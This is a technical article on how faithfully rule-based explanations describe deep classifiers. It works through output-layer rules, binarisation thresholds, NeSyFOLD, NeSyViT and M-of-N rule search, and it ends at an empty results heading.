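# Faithfulness of rule-based explanations of a deep network's output layer

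## Deep classifiers, logical rules and the parts of a network that rules can describe

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into if-then rules that a person can read. The first method dates from 1988. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on methods for feedforward networks, in which signals run one way from input to output. Most of those methods suit shallow networks. In a network with many layers, the rules can cover the whole network or only its last step, a choice that hardly arises in a shallow one. Researchers have found that rules for the last step can be very short and very accurate, while rules for the layers below are much worse. So it matters how much of the network a rule about the last step explains.

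### From input to class

A classifier takes an input, such as an image or a row of a table, and picks one class from a fixed list. A deep classifier does this through a chain of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit holds one number, its activation. To compute that number, the unit multiplies every activation it receives from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ:

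a = φ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

A common choice for φ is the rectified linear function, which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's predictions mostly match the labels in the training data.

The vector of activations that an input produces at a given layer is the input's representation at that layer. The last hidden layer holds the final representation before the class scores. From it the output layer computes one weighted sum z per class, and a function named softmax converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

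p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Softmax doesn't change which class has the largest score, so the network predicts that class. The network is a composition f(x) = o(h(x)), where h is everything up to and including the last hidden layer and o is the output layer.

Image classifiers also contain convolutional kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights, often three by three, that the network applies at every position of an image or of an earlier layer's output. This produces a map of activations that are high where the local patch fits the kernel's pattern. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) studies a typical small network that classifies handwritten digits. It has two convolutional layers of 16 and 8 kernels, then a layer of 128 ordinary units, then softmax. In this network, h(x) is the list of 128 numbers those units output,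 and o maps those numbers to a digit.

### Predicates and rules

Logical rules use statements that are true or false, but activations are numbers. Binarisation turns the numbers into statements by applying a threshold, so that "unit 54 is on" is true when the activation of unit 54 exceeds some value. Odense and d'Avila Garcez choose the threshold that best separates the network's answers from one another. A kernel produces a whole map of activations, so *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) first adds up their absolute values, then counts the kernel as on when the total exceeds its average over the training images. Both methods discard all information about how far above or below the threshold a unit was.

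An if-then rule joins predicates, or their negations, to a conclusion. Townsend and colleagues extracted the rule "if crowd and not grass, then street" from a deep network. Such a simple rule can work because the network was trained only on images of desert roads, forest roads and streets. The researchers named two kernels "crowd" and "grass" after looking at the images that activated them most.

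Several rules with the same conclusion are equivalent to one rule in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of clauses that are each an AND of conditions. For example, "if a and not b, then street" and "if c, then street" combine into "if (a and not b) or c, then street".

An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of its N conditions hold. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, give the example 2-of-{a, not b, c}, which is the same as

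(a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c).

The difference in length between an M-of-N rule and its DNF equivalent grows quickly with N. In a network trained on pictures of clothing, Odense and d'Avila Garcez found a 5-of-13 rule for one first-layer unit, and writing that rule in DNF takes 1,287 clauses of five conditions each. M-of-N rules are also closely related to networks, since such a rule is itself a unit that gives each condition a weight of 1, adds up the weights of the conditions that hold, and compares the sum with M.

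### Which part of the network the rules describe

Given f(x) = o(h(x)), rules can describe the network in three ways. They can describe f, the whole map from input to class, with conditions that mention only input features. They can describe o, the step from the last hidden layer to the class. These rules form an output-layer explanation, which uses hidden units as conditions and leaves h unexplained. Or they can describe every layer in turn, with one set of rules for the classes in terms of the last hidden units, another for those units in terms of the layer below, and so on down to the input.

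Researchers usually classify rule-extraction methods using terms from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). Decompositional extraction derives rules from the network's internal units or weights. Pedagogical extraction uses only inputs and outputs. Eclectic extraction combines the two, using knowledge of the network's internals to assist an ordinary rule-learning algorithm (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018, *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*). *Bern2Edge* (2026), on compiling networks for small devices, still sorts earlier extractors into pedagogical and decompositional.

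The standard pedagogical example is Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm. It relabels the training examples with the network's predictions, then grows a decision tree on them with M-of-N tests at the branching points. Ordinary tree learners have few examples left deep in the tree. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and labels them with the network, so every split in the published experiments used at least 1,000 examples.

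Output-layer rules are hard to classify in this scheme. They are decompositional because their conditions are internal units. Yet they are commonly found by recording the last hidden activations and the network's answer for many inputs, then fitting rules to those pairs. This is TREPAN's strategy, applied to hidden units instead of input features. Townsend and colleagues describe their own method as mostly decompositional and partly pedagogical, because it leaves some layers as black boxes. A reader can therefore infer little from the label "decompositional" about how much of a network the rules cover.

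### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rules give the correct label. Fidelity is the share on which they give the same answer as the network, right or wrong. The two are linked. Where rules and network agree, they are right together or wrong together, so their accuracies can differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree:

|accuracy(rules) − accuracy(network)| ≤ 1 − fidelity

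*NN2Rules* (2022) produces rule lists with 100% fidelity, so they make the same mistakes as the network and have exactly the same accuracy. When fidelity is below 100%, fidelity and accuracy can diverge, as TREPAN's results on two medical and biological data sets show.

| Data set | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Tree fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |

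On heart disease, the tree is wrong on 18.2% of patients but disagrees with the network on only 5.9%, so at least two thirds of its mistakes are also the network's. The promoter tree is a decent classifier, but it describes the network less faithfully than its accuracy suggests, since it matches the truth more often than it matches the network. Because the promoter task has only two classes, the three percentages imply that the tree correctly classifies about 60% of the sequences that the network gets wrong, and misclassifies a further 8.7% of all sequences, which the network had right.

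Papers do not always report both accuracy and fidelity. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports 96.3% accuracy for a network and 94% for the rules extracted from it. If both accuracies were measured on the same inputs, the fidelity could be anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7%. *J-Miner* (2026), which recovers rules from language models fine-tuned as classifiers, measures fidelity directly and reaches at least 90% on three of its tasks with 16 features.

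The gap can be wider when the output is a number instead of a class. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear model to the outputs of a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The linear model explained 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variance in the true costs. The network explained 87% of the variance in the true costs, and a linear model trained directly on the data explained 78%. The 8% of variance that the fitted model missed therefore included what made the network more accurate than a simple model.

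Faithfulness is a stronger demand than either measure. It is how correctly an explanation describes the computation that produces the network's answers. Researchers use the term loosely. Ras and colleagues define fidelity as agreement with the network's input-output mapping and then call an explanation without it unfaithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that some authors use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness. For explanations of single decisions, they define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. They show that each of three existing measures can rank two explanations in the opposite order from another measure. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had already argued for treating faithfulness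 as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard might rule out every explanation.

For rules, the important distinction is between matching a network's behaviour and matching its computation. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, discuss this as mechanistic faithfulness, a concern they take from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. A readable substitute for part of a network may predict the outputs correctly through a different mechanism, and then fail on unfamiliar data.

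### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is an example small enough to check by hand. It is true when exactly one of two inputs, x1 and x2, is true. The example uses two networks, each with two hidden units that are either on (1) or off (0).

In Network A, h1 turns on when x1 + x2 is at least 1, which is the rule "x1 or x2". h2 turns on when x1 + x2 is at least 2, which is the rule "x1 and x2". The output turns on when h1 − h2 is at least 1, which is the rule "h1 and not h2".

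Network B has g1 = (x1 and not x2) and g2 = (x2 and not x1). Its output turns on when g1 + g2 is at least 1, which is the rule "g1 or g2".

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output of A | g1 | g2 | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two output columns are identical, and each output-layer rule is exact for its own network, but the hidden columns differ. In A, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same representation in the last hidden layer, so that layer doesn't distinguish which input was on. B represents those two differently and instead gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same representation.

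The rule "x1 and not x2, or x2 and not x1" is written purely in terms of the input, and it has 100% accuracy and 100% fidelity to both networks. It describes B's intermediate steps correctly but not A's, because A has no unit that is on for "x1 and not x2" alone. Scores based on answers cannot be used to detect this difference. Output-layer rules are tied somewhat more closely to the network, because their conditions refer to actual units. Applying B's rule, "h1 or h2", to A's units gives the wrong prediction on the input (1, 1), so fidelity drops to 75%. Even so, the four inputs do not completely determine A's rule. "Exactly one of h1 and h2" also fits all of them, and only setting the hidden units by hand to (0, 1), a combination no input produces, would distinguish the two rules.

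A and B are hand-made, but explanations of trained networks are ambiguous too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on exclusive-or and listed every possible explanation. They found 56 formulas for the function within the depth they allowed, and 85 subnetworks that computed exclusive-or perfectly on their own. Each subnetwork could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. These counts are high partly because the test is lenient, since a subnetwork that works in isolation need not be the one the full network relies on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even smaller example, in which two units both copy the input and the output is on if either unit is on, so either unit alone reproduces every answer.

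Conversely, networks with different lower layers can have the same output-layer rule. If A keeps its output rule, "h1 and not h2", and its first unit, but h2 is now on whenever x2 is, the network computes "x1 and not x2". Its answer on the input (0, 1) changes from true to false, while the output-layer rule is unchanged and still exact. Two true-or-false inputs allow 16 functions, and any of them is possible under this rule, because the lower layers can compute the function in h1 and keep h2 off.

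Neither "h1 and not h2" nor "g1 or g2" mentions x1 or x2. Turning such a rule into a function of the input requires grounding, which means stating what makes each hidden predicate true. For A, grounding takes two substitutions and gives "(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)". In Odense and d'Avila Garcez's digit classifier, h1 would be one of 128 units, each a weighted sum over the maps of eight kernels, which in turn depend on sixteen more kernels.

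## Replacing the final layers with a rule set

Rules over hidden units can classify images without any grounding, as long as the network keeps computing those units. A researcher can keep a trained network's layers up to some point and replace the rest with a rule set. The remaining layers convert an image into a list of true-or-false statements, which the rules use to assign a class. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) builds hybrids of this kind from image classifiers.

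The original network, VGG16, has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every activation in the previous layer. The rule set replaces all three fully connected layers. Two of these are hidden layers, so the rules cover more than a strict output-layer explanation has to.

### Turning kernels into true or false

After training the network in the ordinary way, Padalkar and colleagues run every training image through it and record the map of activations that each kernel in the last convolutional layer produces. They reduce each map to one number, its norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a is the norm of kernel k's map on a given image, the kernel counts as on when a exceeds the threshold

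θₖ = α · mean(a) + γ · sd(a)

where the mean and standard deviation run over all training images. The researchers set α to 0.6 and γ to 0.7.

Suppose a kernel's norms on four training images are 6, 18, 22 and 34. The mean is 20, the standard deviation is 10, and the threshold is 0.6 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 19. The kernel is off for the first two images and on for the last two. The norms 18 and 22 are close but fall on opposite sides of the threshold, while 22 and 34 become the same value.

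The formula sets a higher threshold, relative to the mean, for selective kernels than for steady ones. A kernel with mean 20 and standard deviation 2 gets a threshold of 13.4, so it is on for nearly every image and is of little use in a rule. The threshold exceeds a kernel's mean only if the standard deviation is more than four sevenths of the mean.

The norm also removes all information about where in the image the kernel responded. A map with its high values at the top left has the same norm as one with the same values at the bottom right. VGG16's first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position in every map, so the original network can use location information that the rules lack.

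Researchers also haven't agreed on a threshold, so whether kernel 54 is "on" depends partly on the network and partly on the researcher's choice. *Elite BackProp* (Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, 2021) used the mean plus one standard deviation. In the example, that threshold is 30, so the kernel is on for one image instead of two.

### Learning default rules with exceptions

The binarised training set is a table with one row per image, one column per kernel, and a column for the image's class. Padalkar and colleagues give this table to FOLD-SE-M, an algorithm that learns default rules. A default rule has a condition that normally justifies the conclusion, plus exceptions that block it. The standard example is "X flies if X is a bird and X is not a penguin".

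To learn a rule for a class, the algorithm treats the images of that class as positive examples and all others as negative. It adds conditions one at a time, looking for ones that keep the positives and exclude the negatives. These conditions form the default part of the rule. When the default part is good enough but still covers some negatives, the algorithm swaps the two groups and calls itself to learn a rule for the wrongly covered images. That rule becomes an exception, with a name such as ab1 (for "abnormal"). Exceptions can have further exceptions, as in *FOLD-RM* (2022), an earlier algorithm of the same family.

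The ratio setting limits how many images the default part of a rule may cover incorrectly for each one it covers correctly. In a longer version of the NeSyFOLD paper, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2023) list a ratio of 0.8 for most of their image sets but 10 for the largest set of rooms. With a ratio of 10, a default that covers 100 images correctly may also cover up to 1,000 incorrectly before the exceptions apply.

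The finished rules form an ordered list, and the first rule whose conditions hold decides the class. The longer version prints this rule set for telling bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens apart:

1. kitchen if cabinet2 and not ab1
2. bedroom if bed1
3. bathroom if sink1_toilet1
4. bathroom if wall2
5. kitchen if cabinet1
6. bedroom if bed2
7. bathroom if wall1
8. kitchen if work_surface1_kitchen_island1

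The exception ab1 holds if bed1 is on and cabinet1 is off. Names like bed1 and cabinet1 each label one of eight kernels, which have only numbers in the network. An automatic procedure chose each label based on the images that activate the kernel most.

Take an image with the following made-up norms, and suppose the other five kernels are off.

| Kernel | Norm | Threshold | State |
|---|---|---|---|
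| cabinet2 | 25 | 19 | on |
| bed1 | 31 | 22 | on |
| cabinet1 | 12 | 17 | off |

Rule 1 requires cabinet2, which is on, but the exception ab1 blocks the rule because bed1 is on and cabinet1 is off. Rule 2 requires only bed1, so the answer is "bedroom". If the norm of cabinet1 rose from 12 to 18, the exception would no longer hold, and rule 1 would give "kitchen" even though bed1 would still be on.

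This rule set is short because the network behind it had extra training to make its kernels selective. For the same three rooms, an ordinarily trained network produces 12 class rules and 14 exceptions, which use twelve different kernels with "bed" in their names. The first rule classifies an image as a kitchen if cabinet1_wall1 is on, unless cabinet4 is off, unless cabinet9_wall13 is on, unless bed3 is on, unless cabinet2 is on and bed7 is off. A further exception adds three more conditions. Few people would find this a helpful explanation of why an image shows a kitchen.

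### How well the rules match the network

The researchers tested the method on scenes from the Places data set, with 5,000 images per class, and on 43 classes of German traffic signs. They compared rules from the ordinarily trained network with rules from a network trained with Elite BackProp, a form of sparse training. Size is the total number of conditions in the rule set, and all figures are averages over five runs.

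| Images | Network accuracy | Fidelity | Rule accuracy | Size | Fidelity, sparse | Rule accuracy, sparse | Size, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 93% | 92% | 28 | 93% | 92% | 12 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 85% | 84% | 49 | 87% | 86% | 16 |
| 5 rooms | 85% | 67% | 64% | 131 | 70% | 67% | 30 |
| 10 rooms | 70% | 46% | 42% | 131 | 49% | 44% | 65 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 94% | 92% | 26 | 92% | 91% | 7 |
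| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | 83% | 79% | 60 | 82% | 78% | 23 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 75% | 418 | 85% | 85% | 99 |

The network accuracies are for the ordinarily trained networks. ERIC, the earlier method of Townsend and colleagues, needed 211 conditions on average, compared with 120 for NeSyFOLD without sparse training. ERIC's fidelity was also a few points lower wherever the two can be compared.

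The four sets of rooms are nested, so they show most directly what happens as classes are added. Fidelity falls from 93% to 46%. The network also becomes less accurate, but the rules' accuracy falls faster, and the gap between them grows from 5 points to 10, 21 and 28. With ten rooms, the rules and the network disagree on more than half of the images, so the rules barely describe the network. This happens even though the researchers made the task easier for the ten-room set by learning the rules only from the tenth of each class's images on which the network was most confident.

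Padalkar and colleagues attribute the loss to binarisation: with more classes, more kernels carry relevant information, and thresholding damages each of them. But the number of classes can't be the whole cause, because fidelity is higher for 43 traffic signs than for five rooms, and it differs by 11 points between the two sets of roads, which have three classes each. The researchers point to the clear edges in pictures of signs, which kernels can detect well. How cleanly the kernels separate the classes seems to matter at least as much as how many classes there are.

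At prediction time, the 13 convolutional layers still compute every condition, and the rules only combine the results. The paper presents the rule set as "a global explanation for the model" and measures interpretability by size, because people in earlier experiments found larger rule sets harder to understand. But each kernel counts as one condition, however much computation produces its output. The eight conditions in the room rules, for example, depend on all 13 convolutional layers, which the rules don't explain.

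The rules are still useful. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that experts could check the top rules for signs of bias, since those cover the most training images. They also suggest adding a class by hand, for example with the rule "beach if sand and water", if the network already has kernels for both. A rule set that people can edit is a practical improvement over three layers of weights, even if parts of the network below it remain unexplained.

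A similar loss appears with units designed to be readable. In *Global Interpretability for ProtoPNet Using Rule-Based Explanations*, Parise and Mac Namee (2025) worked with a network that compares parts of an image with learned example patches, known as prototypes. They kept the neural layers that compute the similarity scores, converted the scores to "present" or "absent", and learned rules for ten bird species. The 71 rules matched the network's output on 70.4% of about 80 test images and were right on 71.6%, while the network was right on 85.1%.

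### Training the network to suit the rules

If thresholding damages activations that were never meant to be binary, one remedy is to change the activations. Elite BackProp does so by giving each class a small group of kernels. During training it keeps a running total, for each class, of how strongly each kernel responds to that class's images. The K kernels with the highest totals are the elite for that class. The NeSyFOLD experiments used K = 5 for the smaller sets and K = 20 for the ten rooms and the traffic signs. When a kernel outside the elite responds to an image of the class, the method adds a penalty to the training loss:

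penalty = λ × (kernel's total ÷ total of the K-th elite kernel) × activation

If the last elite kernel has a total of 100, the penalty on a kernel's activation has weight 0.8 for a kernel with a total of 80 and 0.1 for one with a total of 10. The weight is greatest for kernels that narrowly missed being elite, so the penalty removes near-duplicates such as the many "bed" kernels.

Kasioumis and colleagues measured the effect by fitting decision trees to the network's predictions. On three kinds of road, Elite BackProp raised fidelity from 82.4% to 89.9% and cut the number of kernels in the rules from 44 to 12. On six kinds of animal, it raised fidelity from 57.7% to 72.7%. The networks lost no accuracy in either case. A different penalty, which suppresses kernel activations regardless of class, produced almost equal sparsity on the road images but reached only 84.4% fidelity. The benefit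 therefore seems to come much more from tying kernels to classes than from sparsity.

In the NeSyFOLD experiments, sparse training mainly made the rules shorter. Their average size fell from 120 conditions to 36, while average fidelity rose only from 78% to 80%. Most of that rise came from the traffic-sign data, where results varied widely between runs. Without that data, average fidelity rose from 78.0% to 78.8%.

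Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, identify binarisation after training as the root cause of lost accuracy and move it into training. Their method assigns K kernels to each class in advance. It subtracts each kernel's threshold from its norm, squashes the difference to a value between 0 and 1, and trains the network to make this value 1 for the kernels assigned to the image's class and 0 for all others. Compared with NeSyFOLD plus Elite BackProp, accuracy rose by 9% and rule sets shrank by 53% on average, which brought the rules to within 3% of the network's accuracy.

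One of the two methods assigns kernels to classes at random. The researchers then choose the link between a kernel and a class and impose it through the loss function, so the extracted rules cannot be said to reveal a link that was already in the network. Elite BackProp is milder because it strengthens existing associations between kernels and classes, but it also changes the network's weights. Rules extracted afterwards describe the retrained network, and they are evidence about the original only to the extent that the two networks work alike.

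### A new concept layer for vision transformers

*Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) adapts the approach to vision transformers, which have no convolutional kernels. The paper's model divides an image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch as a vector. In each of the model's 12 blocks, attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the others. One extra vector, the CLS token, belongs to no patch and collects a summary of the image. A standard classification head computes the class scores from the 768 numbers in that vector.

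The NeSyViT method replaces the classification head with a sparse concept layer of 128 units, each of which outputs a value between 0 and 1. The researchers start from weights pretrained on a large image collection and train the model for 50 epochs with a sum of three losses.

The main one is a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the outputs for images of the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. For image i it is

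Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

Here zᵢ is the normalised output of the concept layer, p runs over the set P(i) of other images in the batch with the same label, and a runs over all other images in the batch. The parameter τ controls how sharply the loss separates near images from far ones.

An entropy loss pushes each unit towards 0 or 1. For a unit with value z, the loss is −[z log z + (1 − z) log(1 − z)], which is 0.69 at z = 0.5 and only 0.06 at z = 0.99. The remaining term is the average activation, and minimizing it keeps most units off. After training, the researchers round every unit at 0.5 and give the resulting table to FOLD-SE-M.

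| Images | Standard transformer, accuracy | NeSyViT, accuracy | Rule-set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 99% | 100% | 2 |
| 3 rooms | 98% | 99% | 3 |
| 5 rooms | 90% | 98% | 5 |
| 10 rooms | 76% | 94% | 14 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 97% | 99% | 3 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 91% | 98% | 5 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 51 |

NeSyViT is on average 5.14 points more accurate than the standard transformer. The same paper reports that NeSyFOLD with sparse training is on average 10.14 points less accurate than its network. The NeSyFOLD tables imply a larger loss of about 12 points, perhaps because the 10.14-point figure is measured against the retrained networks.

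A gain in accuracy from replacing a neural layer with rules would be surprising, and these results don't show that the rules caused one, because the models' training also differed. The standard transformer was trained with an ordinary classification loss, while NeSyViT was trained with the three losses above. A fairer test would compare the rules with an ordinary linear head on the same 128 units. That would show whether the rules themselves improve accuracy or only preserve a gain from contrastive training.

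The preprint by Padalkar and Gupta (2025) lists short rules for the ten rooms, including "bathroom if unit 81", "kitchen if unit 41" and "bedroom if unit 14 and not unit 83". The researchers write that training encourages each unit to respond mainly to images of one class. If unit 81 has become a bathroom detector, then "bathroom if unit 81" is accurate but explains almost nothing about how the model recognises bathrooms. The bathroom and kitchen rules need only one condition each because the layers below have already separated the classes. All 12 transformer blocks and the concept layer stay neural at prediction time.

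The "original network" that such rules might explain could be either of two transformers. The standard transformer has a classification head but no concept layer, so a rule about unit 81 doesn't refer to anything in it. The modified transformer has the concept layer but can't output a class without the rules, so it has no independent predictions to compare with theirs. The paper therefore compares accuracies and doesn't report fidelity.

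Padalkar and Gupta say that the rule set "is not merely post-hoc" and acts as the decision layer. This is right, and because the rules are the last step of the new model, they are perfectly faithful to that step. The same holds for the NeSyFOLD hybrid. But NeSyFOLD without sparse training leaves the convolutional layers unchanged, so its rules can also approximately describe the layers they replace, and fidelity measures how good the approximation is. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of symbolic explanation methods, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano complain that the literature mixes extraction from finished networks with designs that are hybrid from the start. NeSyViT belongs with the hybrids, although its title refers to rule extraction.

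### Rules from named concepts to classes

NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT learn rules first and interpret the units afterwards. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, reversed this order with a network that takes named concepts as input, such as "has a black wing", each with a value between 0 and 1, and predicts the class from them. For images, a separate network trained on human annotations first computes the concepts.

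The special part is the first layer of the concept-to-class network, which learns to rely on few concepts. For each class, it measures the relevance γⱼ of concept j by adding up the absolute values of all weights leaving that concept. It then turns the relevances into shares and rescales them so that the largest is 1:

αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ), α̃ⱼ = αⱼ / max(α)

The layer multiplies each concept by its α̃ before using it. The training loss includes the entropy of the shares, −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ, which is lowest when one concept has all the relevance.

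Suppose three concepts have relevances 4, 3.8 and 1, and τ is 1. Their rescaled values are 1, 0.82 and 0.05. The method keeps concepts with a value of at least 0.5, so it drops the third. For every example, it then rounds the two remaining concepts to true or false and records whether the network predicted the class. Each true/false combination with a positive prediction becomes one clause of a DNF formula, such as "c1 and not c2". The method adds clauses in order of how many examples they cover, as long as this improves accuracy on held-out data.

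This procedure loses information in two places. Rounding merges different inputs. Barbiero and colleagues note, for example, that the concept values (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (0, 1). The formula also leaves out the third concept, which the network still receives multiplied by 0.05, so that concept can occasionally change the network's answer.

The four test tasks were predicting whether intensive-care patients would recover, whether a country is an electoral democracy, whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and which of 200 species a bird belongs to.

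| Task | Network accuracy | Fidelity of the formulas | What lies below the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 79.1% | 79.1% | Nothing neural: rescaled patient data |
| Democracy | 94.5% | 90.9% | A network that computes 82 indices from 483 indicators |
| Odd or even digit | 99.8% | 99.6% | An image network that recognises the digit |
| Bird species | 93.0% | 99.9% | An image network that recognises 312 attributes |

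The 99.9% figure for birds probably makes the formulas look more faithful than they are, because it probably measures how often each species' formula agrees with the network's yes-or-no answer for that species. Each species makes up about 0.5% of the images, so a formula that never fires would agree about 99.5% of the time. If the formulas instead named the same species as the network on 99.9% of images, they would be about as accurate as the network, which is 11 points more accurate than a decision tree on this task. But the paper describes its formulas in general as slightly less accurate than the trees' rules.

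The formulas also vary between training runs. Barbiero and colleagues trained networks on five splits of the data and measured how often the same concepts reappeared in the formulas. The score was 100% for digits but 46% for democracy, 36% for birds and 29% for intensive care. A formula may therefore describe one trained network well without showing which concepts the task requires.

The concept-to-class network makes the predictions rather than the formulas, whereas NeSyFOLD predicts with its rules. For images, the concept network below it is also neural. Barbiero and colleagues call their approach "very close to a white box model", which is fair for the step from concepts to classes when fidelity is high, but not for the step from images to concepts. For digits, the method finds that a number is odd if it is a one, three, five, seven or nine. The formula is correct, and the paper reports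 that no competing method found it. But it assumes the digit has already been recognised, which is the hard part of the task.

The formulas have the lowest fidelity on the intensive care task, predicting recovery, which is the only one of the four where they start from the input data instead of another network's output. Four tasks are too few to settle the cause, and the network also does worst on this task. Still, the formulas agree with the network most closely on the two image tasks, where another network has already turned pixels into concepts that nearly determine the class.

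## Why short rules fit the output layer better than the hidden layers

Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested whether rules can also describe the layers that turn pixels into useful features. They went through trained image classifiers one layer at a time and searched for the best M-of-N rule for individual units, using the units directly below as conditions. *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) gives a longer account of the same experiments.

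The rules for each layer took the network's own activations from the layer below as input. Errors in one layer's rules therefore couldn't affect the inputs to the next, and each score reflects a single step of the network.

### Choosing thresholds and searching for rules

A rule for a hidden unit needs a threshold for that unit and one for each of its inputs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez choose these thresholds by information gain, the amount by which a yes-or-no split reduces uncertainty about something else. They measure uncertainty as the entropy, in bits, of the proportions of the possible outcomes.

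Suppose a network labels five images "3" and five "8", which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If a threshold has four of the 3s above it and the other six images below, the upper group has an entropy of 0 and the lower group has 0.65 bits. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so the threshold reduces the entropy by 0.61 bits. A threshold with three 3s and two 8s above it reduces the entropy by only 0.03 bits.

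The researchers pick the threshold for the unit that a rule describes so that it gives the most information about the network's predicted class. They pick the threshold for each input so that it gives the most information about whether that unit is on. The same input can therefore count as on in the rule for one unit and off in the rule for another. A convolutional kernel has one activation per position, so they extract a rule only for the position whose activation gives the most information about the class.

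Even the best position may carry very little information about the class. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing, Odense found that the best position for one first-layer kernel had an information gain of 0.05 bits, while the maximum for a single threshold is 1 bit. The threshold on such a unit depends on a weak relationship with the class, and it may not fall where the unit's activations divide most naturally.

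The number of possible M-of-N rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. To keep the search manageable, the researchers sort the inputs by the absolute size of their weights and negate those with negative weights. They then consider only rules whose conditions are the first N inputs in this order, and try every M for each N. With 128 inputs, that leaves 8,256 rules, plus one trivial rule that always fires and one that never does.

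Odense proves that this ordering finds the most accurate M-of-N rule if the inputs are binary and the test covers every combination of them once. But real activations are correlated, so two inputs with large weights may carry the same information. A third input with a smaller weight may then be more useful than the second, and the search can miss the best rule.

### Trading error against complexity

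The error of a rule R is the share of test inputs on which it disagrees with the network about whether the unit is on:

E(R) = (1/|I|) Σ |R(x) − N(x)|

Here I is the set of test inputs, and R(x) and N(x) are the values, 1 or 0, that the rule and the network respectively give for input x. Error is therefore 1 minus fidelity, measured separately for each unit.

Complexity depends on the length of the rule in disjunctive normal form. An M-of-N rule has (N choose M) clauses of M conditions each, so its length is M × (N choose M). The researchers take the logarithm and divide it by the logarithm of the greatest possible length for a unit with n inputs:

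C(R) = log[M × (N choose M)] / log[m × (n choose m)], with m = (n + 1)/2, rounded up

A 2-of-3 rule for a unit with 128 inputs has a length of 2 × 3 = 6, and the natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79. For n = 128, m is 65 and the greatest length is about 1.5 × 10³⁹, with a logarithm of 90.2. The complexity is 1.79/90.2, or about 0.02.

The search returns the rule with the lowest loss, L(R) = E(R) + βC(R). A larger β favours shorter rules. Odense lists four rules for a first-layer unit in the Fashion-MNIST network, which takes its 25 inputs from a 5×5 pixel patch. The last three columns show the loss for different values of β.

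| Rule | E | C | L, β = 0.1 | L, β = 0.2 | L, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-6 | 0.061 | 0.227 | 0.084 | 0.106 | 0.288 |
| 2-of-4 | 0.077 | 0.138 | 0.091 | 0.105 | 0.215 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.199 |
| 1-of-1 | 0.330 | 0.000 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.330 |

The 3-of-6 rule is best at β = 0.1, the 2-of-4 rule is narrowly best at 0.2, and the 2-of-3 rule is best at 1. The table also shows that complexity scores are not directly comparable between layers of different widths. A 2-of-3 rule scores 0.10 here but only 0.02 for a unit with 128 inputs, although it is equally easy to read in both cases.

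### Results for three networks trained on digits

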